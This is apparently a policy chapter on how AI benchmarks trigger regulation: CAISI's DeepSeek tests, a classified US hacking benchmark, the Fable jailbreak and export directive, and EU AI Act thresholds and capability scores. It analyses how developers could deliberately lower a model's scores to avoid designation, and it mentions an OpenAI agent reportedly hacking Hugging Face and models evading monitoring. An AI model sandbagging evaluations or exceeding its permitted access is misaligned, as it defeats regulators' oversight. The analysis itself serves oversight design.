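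Landow defended 75 percent recall by comparing it with the alternatives available in 2012. The same argument today would start from the recall that current tools achieve on the documents in the case and the cost of finding more. As review gets cheaper, a party will find it harder to argue that the cost of higher recall is out of proportion to the dispute.

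## The US classified benchmark for frontier AI models

In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. Outsiders cannot see the tasks or the scores, whereas lawyers can argue about a 75 percent recall target because the figure and the research behind it are public. Officials had restricted new models from two companies before the benchmark was due.

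### CAISI's voluntary tests

The government already had a public testing programme at CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI models. US developers take part voluntarily. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. CAISI can also test an *open-weight* model without an agreement, because anyone can download the model's parameters.

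In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, on nine benchmarks in five fields and compared it with American models. Two of the nine used questions that CAISI considered safe from leaking into training data. One of these was PortBench, a test CAISI wrote itself in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. The table shows five of the nine results.

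| Benchmark | Questions held back? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | No | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Yes | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | No | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | No | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |

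In DeepSeek's own report, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Most of the difference came from the choice of tests. CAISI had committed to its list before seeing any results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a set-up error unlikely.

The table doesn't establish that DeepSeek trained its model on the public tests. DeepSeek trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 16 on PortBench, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, trails Opus by 6 and 19. PortBench may separate strong models from weaker ones better than an older test on which every model now scores above 70 percent.

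CAISI combined its results with a method from school testing, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. The probability that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converted each model's ability to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of just under 30 points. On a task that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

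The combined score depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gave each field equal weight, regardless of how many benchmarks it contained. In a simple average of the published percentages, DeepSeek trails Opus 4.6 by about five points if all nine tests count equally, and by about eight if all five fields count equally, because the hacking test and the abstract puzzles then count for more.

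Readers can make such checks only because CAISI published the details. For instance, it explains in its notes that it estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the challenges, and that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and computing budgets.

CAISI's work may also influence purchasing. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will help the General Services Administration, which ran the approved list for fingerprint software, evaluate AI for procurement.

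### The text of Executive Order 14409

Trump had planned to sign an AI order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected. He signed a narrower version on 2 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to do two things. They had to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could:

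- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access

The deadline was 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order does not mention CAISI. The agencies only had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director.

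The threshold serves only as a trigger, because no score in the order bars a model from release. The 30-day period ends when the model is released to partners, and the order does not specify how long a developer must wait after that before releasing it to the public.

The order is less clear about who decides whether an individual model meets the threshold. It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director immediately after a sentence about setting the threshold, so the most natural reading is that the director sets the threshold. Tech Policy Press reads the order as also giving the director the final decision on whether a given model has crossed it. The order also doesn't specify what testing comes before a designation, because the 30 days of access apply to models that are already covered.

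Under the final clause of section 3, nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing AI models. The clause limits only how officials may interpret section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws, including any existing power to stop a release.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but said it built "significant institutional architecture", including the classified benchmarks and a government-managed review period before release.

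### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

According to KQ2, Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a public release would be too dangerous. The company gave about 40 organisations access to a preview, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). It later released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against misuse.

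On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). An official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the directive (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The government did not publish it (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026).

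Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood the cause to be a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, in which someone had asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

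This account comes from Anthropic, the company affected by the order, and the government has not published its own. Anthropic may have been right that this jailbreak was harmless. But a narrow jailbreak can be early evidence that a wider one exists, and Anthropic itself expected people to find universal jailbreaks eventually.

The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then lifted them, saying that Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns, as NDTV reported.

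### The limited release of GPT-5.6

When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and National Cyber Director's office asked it to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The administration was still building its testing framework.

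OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it opened the model to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But according to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, which implies that it could also refuse access.

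Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had agreed to a request, whereas Anthropic had been given an order and had no choice. OpenAI still objected to the process, writing that government control of early access should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. It presented the preview as the quickest route to a general release. Axios reported that the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the preview began.

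### Decisions made without the benchmark

Officials restricted and released these models before the classified benchmark was due. The agencies may have had draft tests by then, but no one has publicly attributed any of the decisions to a score.

Even a finished benchmark would not have settled the Fable dispute, because it was meant to measure what a model can do, and the dispute was about whether Fable's safeguards would stop people from using those abilities. Two models with identical hacking scores can differ greatly in how easily a user gets past their refusals. To decide whether to recall Fable, officials needed to know how many attempts a jailbreak took, how much of the model's ability it unlocked, and whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

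A capability score was more relevant to GPT-5.6. OpenAI reported that the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks for an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The company added that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used" and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

A company's concerns about another company's product could also reach a cabinet member without passing through the test centre. Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). This does not show that Amazon's complaint led to the directive.

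In the summer of 2026, federal officials could consider whatever they chose, but developers had no published score to aim for. Virginia's rule for police face recognition had the opposite weakness, because it used a published score to determine which software police could use and left little room to consider how they would use it.

### The August framework and the charge of licensing

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but had not published it by 13 October. On that date, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to the document, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

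Conner also made the fullest case against the framework in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though none did alone, because the government now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The controls on Anthropic made the threat credible, and OpenAI complied two weeks later. Congress had not explicitly authorised any of this.

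Conner also worries that officials could abuse secret rules. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. In Conner's hypothetical examples, officials give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or hold back a company while its competitor releases a similar product.

The administration's formal answer is in the order, which makes participation voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. No statute or published rule requires a developer to get approval. OpenAI received a request rather than an order, and Anthropic had already released Fable when the government acted, so neither case is a straightforward refusal of a licence.

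But a request carries more weight when the government making it has just forced a competitor to withdraw its best products. Whatever the request is called, a developer deciding whether to cooperate will consider the likely consequences of refusing. Two cases in one month are limited evidence of a permanent system, though by December observers were treating approval as normal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

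Conner's argument that the controls contradicted the order is weaker. The order's no-licensing clause covers only the order's section on frontier models, and the Commerce Department used export law. The department's action therefore did not violate the clause, though it may have conflicted with the order's spirit.

### The case for secrecy and speed

Governments have good reasons to hide the content of a hacking test. Realistic tasks may use unpatched software flaws, and publishing them would help attackers. A list of the skills that worry the NSA could reveal something about the agency's own methods. Secrecy also keeps developers from tuning their models to the test, as it does with NIST's photographs and fingerprints.

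If a public model let people hack into hospitals, officials could not wait for a consultation. In June they had no oversight system, so they used export controls, which KQ2 calls a "cudgel". Conner agrees that the executive branch may sometimes need to act against a model, and that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic also supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that power rests on a statute and a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

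These arguments are much stronger for hiding the tasks than for hiding the rules. An attacker learns nothing useful from knowing how long a review lasts, what a developer must submit or who hears a complaint. NIST's face recognition tests show that an agency can keep its data secret while publishing its procedures and everyone's scores. The threshold is harder to justify publishing, because developers could exploit it.

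Delaying a release also helps only for a limited time. CAISI found that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about eight months, and DeepSeek publishes its weights. If that gap holds for hacking, restrictions on an American model give defenders perhaps eight months to repair their systems before anyone can download a comparable model. That time could be very valuable, but only if defenders get early access to the American model and use it. The order allows early access by letting trusted partners have covered models first.

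### How a secret trigger affects developers

Suppose the benchmark runs from 0 to 100 and developers know that a model is covered if it scores 50 or higher. A company whose model would score 52 could avoid the designation by lowering its score to 49, while one whose model would score 44 has no reason to change its score.

Now suppose the threshold is secret, and developers think it is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60.

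| Score without manipulation | Manipulated score | Chance of being covered, public threshold of 50 | Chance of being covered, secret threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 49 | Falls from 100% to 0% | Falls from 60% to 45% |
| 44 | 41 | 0% either way | Falls from 20% to 5% |

Keeping the threshold secret greatly reduces the benefit of manipulation for a model near the line. But it also gives the developer of a weaker model a small reason to manipulate, which a public threshold would not. A cautious developer might instead offer the weaker model for review, and the government would then have more models to examine than under a public threshold.

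The threshold may not stay secret, because the order lets developers ask whether a model under development is covered, and each answer reveals something about where the threshold lies. A company that could submit versions whose scores it knew could halve the possible range with each answer, so five answers would narrow a 20-point range to less than one point. In practice, the company would have to guess its scores on the classified test, which would make its estimate rougher. The government could also limit how often a developer may ask, as NIST limits entries to its face recognition tests.

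The score also depends on how much computing the tester lets the model use. OpenAI reported that all three versions of GPT-5.6 scored higher on a hacking benchmark when they had more time to reason. CAISI fixed a computing budget for each model to compare them fairly. An attacker has no such limit, so a test meant to trigger a security review should give the model as much computing as a serious attacker could afford. Otherwise a dangerous model could fall below the threshold because the tester stopped too early.

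Developers' fear of a recall may matter more than the threshold. A review of up to 30 days is a small burden for a company that has seen its competitor's best models become unavailable for nearly three weeks. If review protected a developer from such a recall, the developer would want its model to be covered and would lose the usual incentive to score low. But Anthropic's experience suggests that cooperation offers little protection. According to its statement, it had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and the government still restricted the model.

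### Appeals and outside checks

A developer who thinks the government has misjudged its model has few ways to contest the assessment. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. It provides for sharing assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn which tasks its model completed or whether the tester made a mistake. By contrast, police in Virginia could request a review of an unlisted algorithm, and fingerprint companies that fail NIST's test can try again.

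A developer might instead challenge a restriction under other laws. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes a commentator who expected the courts to settle the disputes over these models. The commentator thought national security would make such cases hard to win, and asked who besides the companies would have standing to sue. A company may also prefer not to sue because it depends on the government's goodwill for its next release.

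Outsiders face a greater obstacle because they cannot tell whether the test measures anything useful. CAISI's report on DeepSeek gave readers enough information to question the weights it used and the hacking score it estimated. A classified benchmark could have the same weaknesses, but only people with a security clearance could find them. By contrast, the European Union's criteria for classifying powerful models are in public legislation, and British government testers publish results from their hacking tests.

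The NSA has a further interest in the outcome. The Daily Signal cites an Axios report that the agency was using Mythos Preview in April. Experience with the model probably helps it write a realistic test. But an agency that uses AI models to hack or defend networks may also want early access to strong ones for its own work, and under the framework a designation gives the government that access.

### White House influence over the testers

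On 26 June, soon after Trump signed the order, the office of Republican senator Ted Budd released a letter from him about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd asked the White House to let publication continue "to the extent possible", arguing that the findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with CAISI.

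CAISI kept publishing for a time, since NIST's website lists its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Its director, Chris Fall, had resigned after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. When he resigned, NDTV wrote that the centre had been on the sidelines of some of the administration's biggest AI decisions.

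The centre was also renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources*, 2026).

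Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The arrangement may improve coordination, because the people who decide about a model will hear directly from those who tested it. It also gives the testers a reason to produce the results their superiors want. Publishing the test results would be a partial safeguard, because outsiders could see if an official had overridden a reassuring or alarming result.

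### External auditors and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the administration added a separate set of promises when Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a safety accord, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force soon told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

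The accord had no dates until the companies met the task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has now agreed to do:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
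| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and Faisal adds that it carries no penalty for missing a deadline. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Under the schedule, the companies hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Each company also writes its own standards, so it could receive a clean audit against undemanding rules. An auditor could still be useful by checking whether the company does what it claims, which outsiders currently can't verify. But six audits against six different sets of standards would not show which company is safest. To compare the companies, the task force would have to settle on common requirements, as NIST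 did before it certified fingerprint software.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress is considering whether to give the government these powers by statute. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July. It would have required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that varied by the developer's size. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, has since revised it. Hashim and colleagues compare her version with two newer bills.

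| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
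| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act comes closest to what critics say the administration already does, but it would put the power to approve releases into a statute that people can read, amend and cite in court.

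Hashim considers the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, not just before release, which matters because a company's staff may use its most capable model for months before any customer sees it. Evaluators who work inside the company could also see how much effort went into a test, which helps them detect an underperforming model. The risk is that they come to see the company's problems as their own, as inspectors stationed with one firm sometimes do.

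The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim reads as a power to ban fully automated AI research. That power would make it much more important to settle whether CAISI's staff answer to the Commerce Department or the White House.

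Hashim thinks the bill's main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028.

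## Benchmarks for classifying AI models under the EU AI Act

The European Union sets out its criteria in a public statute, the AI Act of 2024, whereas the United States keeps its criterion for a covered frontier model secret. The Act regulates *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Developers have extra duties if a model carries *systemic risk*, meaning it could seriously harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Benchmarks are one way to decide whether a model carries this risk, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has received a detailed proposal for using them.

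### Article 51 and Annex XIII

Article 51 of the Act gives two grounds for classifying a model as a systemic risk. The first is that the model has *high-impact capabilities*, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Evaluators are supposed to establish this with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The second ground is a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

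Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider in such a decision, including the model's size, its training data, the computing used to train it, the kinds of input and output it handles, how many businesses and people use it, and "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities". The annex does not name a benchmark or give a score.

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in total. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model is an exception. A model above the threshold can still be released, but Article 55 requires the developer to test it, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

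### Training compute as a guide to capability

A compute threshold has practical advantages. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, nobody has to choose or protect a set of test questions, and deliberately wrong answers don't change it. But compute is only an input to training, while the Act's classification is meant to reflect what the model can do. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) point out in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* that capability can depend greatly on the quality of the training data, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

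The link between compute and capability is also changing over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes training after the initial stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post notes that the company's largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan's claim covers only most of the 2026 models.

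California's SB 53, which sets safety duties for large developers, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below this threshold, although some were among the best in the world. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. An OpenAI agent had hacked the site in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

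The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so Kaplan's disclosure is weaker evidence against it. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is at half of California's threshold but five times the EU's. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026 and expects it to cover more Claude models, which implies that some of them fall between the two thresholds. But the EU's threshold will face the same problem if training keeps getting more efficient. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, then in about two years developers could use 10^25 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 today.

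A low threshold also has critics. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in the US Congress that sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and the investor David Sacks objects that it would eventually cover start-ups far from the frontier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks and McCandlish could both be right. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford 10^25 operations, so a fixed threshold may come to cover unremarkable models. It may also miss exceptional models that the most efficient developers build with less computing.

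### Pretraining loss as an alternative

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies set common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One drawback is that loss takes no account of *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives Kaplan's examples, which use Anthropic's internal index of capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The comparisons are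 rough, because the two companies measure loss on different text and the index results came from different test set-ups.

Loss can also improve faster than capability. METR, an independent evaluation group, estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but measures of capability have not sped up to match. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety risks. Anthropic instead proposes testing what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models is done by AI. Outside evaluators would have access to the company's internal processes.

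### A capability score for the Commission

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose measuring finished models directly. They wrote the proposal as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Their advice does not represent Commission policy, as stated in the study.

They suggest a basket of six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Best score in the study's early 2025 tests |
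|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 81% |
| GPQA-diamond | Answer very hard science questions | 72% |
| MATH-level-5 | Solve difficult mathematics problems | 95% |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (part) | Repair faults in real software | Not run |
| MLE-Bench (part) | Build machine-learning systems | Not run |

The benchmarks had to be widely accepted, general, public and affordable. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest $1,000 in computing charges or three days of one skilled person's time as rough guides to cost. For the software repair benchmark, they would use 50 of the 500 tasks.

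To combine the scores, they use *principal component analysis*, a statistical method that finds the direction in which a set of results varies most. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, so this direction can serve as a measure of general capability. Hobbhahn and colleagues ran 33 models on the first four benchmarks, put the results on a common scale and found that the main direction accounted for 69 percent of the variation. The resulting formula for the total score *S* is

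*S* = 2.60*M* + 3.27*G* + 2.30*L* + 1.98*H* − 5.25

Here *M* is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, *G* on GPQA-diamond, *L* on MATH-level-5 and *H* on HumanEval, each written as a fraction.

The formula ranks models but does not set the cut-off score. A regulator sets it by choosing a reference model that it considers borderline and using that model's score. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration, which gave a cut-off of 0.99.

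To avoid testing every small model on everything, they also propose screening. A developer would first run MMLU-Pro and stop if the model scored below 65 percent. Otherwise, the developer would run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with minimums of 40 and 45 percent. Only models that met these minimums would take the remaining tests and receive a total score. All these percentages are illustrative.

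### A worked example with three models

The scores of models A, B and C below are invented. GPT-4o's are from the study.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Total score | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | 63.8% |
| A | 78% | 50% | 60% | 90% | 1.58 | 69.5% |
| B | 64% | 55% | 85% | 95% | 2.05 | 74.8% |
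| C | 72% | 42% | 48% | 86% | 0.80 | 62.0% |

Model A's total is (2.60 × 0.78) + (3.27 × 0.50) + (2.30 × 0.60) + (1.98 × 0.90) − 5.25 = 1.58, which is above the cut-off, so Model A has high-impact capabilities. Model C passes the screening, but its total is below the cut-off.

Model B has the highest total, but that total would never be calculated, because B's MMLU-Pro score is one point below the first screening mark and its developer could stop testing there. B might be designed for mathematicians and programmers and have patchy general knowledge, but such a model could still be dangerous. A regulator could avoid missing such a model by exempting only models that scored low on all three screening tests. This would add little cost, since Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the second pair of tests as cheap to run.

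The simple average and the weighted total put the same models above and below GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues found nearly equal weights after putting the benchmarks on a common scale, and they recommend a simplified version if the regulator wants one that more people can understand. The simpler version also avoids a rounding problem. The published formula, with its rounded weights, gives GPT-4o a score of 0.98, just below the cut-off that GPT-4o is used to define.

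### How precise is the cut-off?

When Hobbhahn and colleagues tested their ranking by removing one benchmark at a time, the order of the models changed little, with rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.93. The 33 models form 528 pairs, and a correlation in that range means that about 20 of those pairs reversed order.

That correlation is good for a research ranking. But a regulator mainly needs to know whether models near the cut-off stay on the same side of it, and a correlation for the whole list does not show this. In the study, Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o's 0.99. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, and four more correct answers would have put Mistral Large above the cut-off.

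How a tester runs the model can matter far more than a few questions. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st of 33 because it kept reaching its output limit before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues call this a fault in their tests and describe the table as a proof of concept. But under their screening rule, R1's score of 50 percent on MMLU-Pro would have exempted it. A developer whose model failed for the same reason would have no incentive to find the fault. An official who knew the model's training compute could at least notice that its score was suspiciously low, which is a good reason to keep both measures.

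The choice of reference model matters most. Nine of the 33 models reach the cut-off when the reference is GPT-4o, but only two do when it is OpenAI's o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues had suggested by July 2025 that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic than GPT-4o. They leave the choice, and therefore how many companies have the extra duties, to the enforcement authority because it depends on law, policy and attitudes to risk.

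### Saturated benchmarks and six-monthly updates

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected in 2025 that HumanEval had reached this point and that MMLU-Pro soon would. GPQA-diamond, which they called clearly unsaturated, now leaves little room for higher scores. GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent on it in CAISI's tests, and more capable models have appeared since.

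They count a benchmark as saturated, and so retire it, only when the three most capable models all score within one percentage point of the maximum. Three models that scored 96, 97 and 98 percent would not meet that condition, even though the remaining questions might have wrong official answers. The regulator may lower the assumed maximum to allow for such errors, and probably should for old benchmarks.

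Saturation also narrows the range of total scores above the cut-off. A model with perfect results on all four tests would score 4.90. With GPT-4o as the reference, the cut-off is 3.9 points below that maximum. If the reference model instead got 95 percent on every test, the cut-off would be 4.39, only half a point below the maximum. Small differences in how developers ran the tests could then determine which models were classified as having systemic risk.

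Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore recommend replacing saturated benchmarks and reviewing the cut-off every six months. Each change of benchmarks would require new benchmark weights and new results for the reference model, so the reference model's developer would have to keep it available. Companies would also have to plan for a cut-off that might change before their next model was ready.

A higher cut-off would release some older models from the extra duties, even though they had not changed, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A higher cut-off would also let a small regulator concentrate on new models, and Stan reports that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff. But if a model could help someone design a weapon last year, it can still do so after a better model appears. A fixed minimum for particularly dangerous abilities would be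 safer than a purely relative cut-off.

### Protections against gaming

Since the cut-off is a trigger, developers may gain by scoring low. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several protections:

- The regulator would prescribe the test procedure in detail, including the number of runs and the tools available to the model.
- Developers could not train on the test questions, whether to raise scores or to lower them.
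- If the regulator got a substantially better result with the developer's stated method, the regulator's result would count.
- The regulator could use hidden questions, and could look for manipulation through statistical checks and reports from whistleblowers.

They also expect reputation to discourage cheating, because customers use the same benchmarks to compare products. This deterrent works best while customers care about these particular tests. A company could accept a poor result on an old benchmark and advertise its results on newer ones.

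The screening rule makes manipulation easier. Model A in the example would have to lose about 18 percentage points on GPQA-diamond to bring its total score below the cut-off, but just over 13 points on MMLU-Pro to fail the first screening test. A model that scored 66 percent on MMLU-Pro would have to lose just over one point to fail. Nobody would then calculate a total score that might look suspicious.

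Developers need access to benchmark questions to test their own models, but public questions leak into training data and raise scores. When a score triggers regulatory review, one that is too high is less dangerous than one that is too low, since it brings an extra model under review. Hidden questions help the regulator check for both errors, provided it has the staff to run the tests itself.

### Adding safety benchmarks

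A model with middling scores in general abilities such as mathematics and programming might still give useful instructions for a biological weapon. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes a second trigger based on safety benchmarks, which test for harmful abilities and behaviour. Joaquin Vanschoren was also one of the three experts behind the capability score. Both studies were written for the Joint Research Centre and are advisory.

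He would start by giving every model a cheap test of general capability and a quick check for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored high, raised warning signs or were intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis would then take more expensive tests. These would cover the four risks that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess:

- large-scale cyberattacks
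- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control over AI

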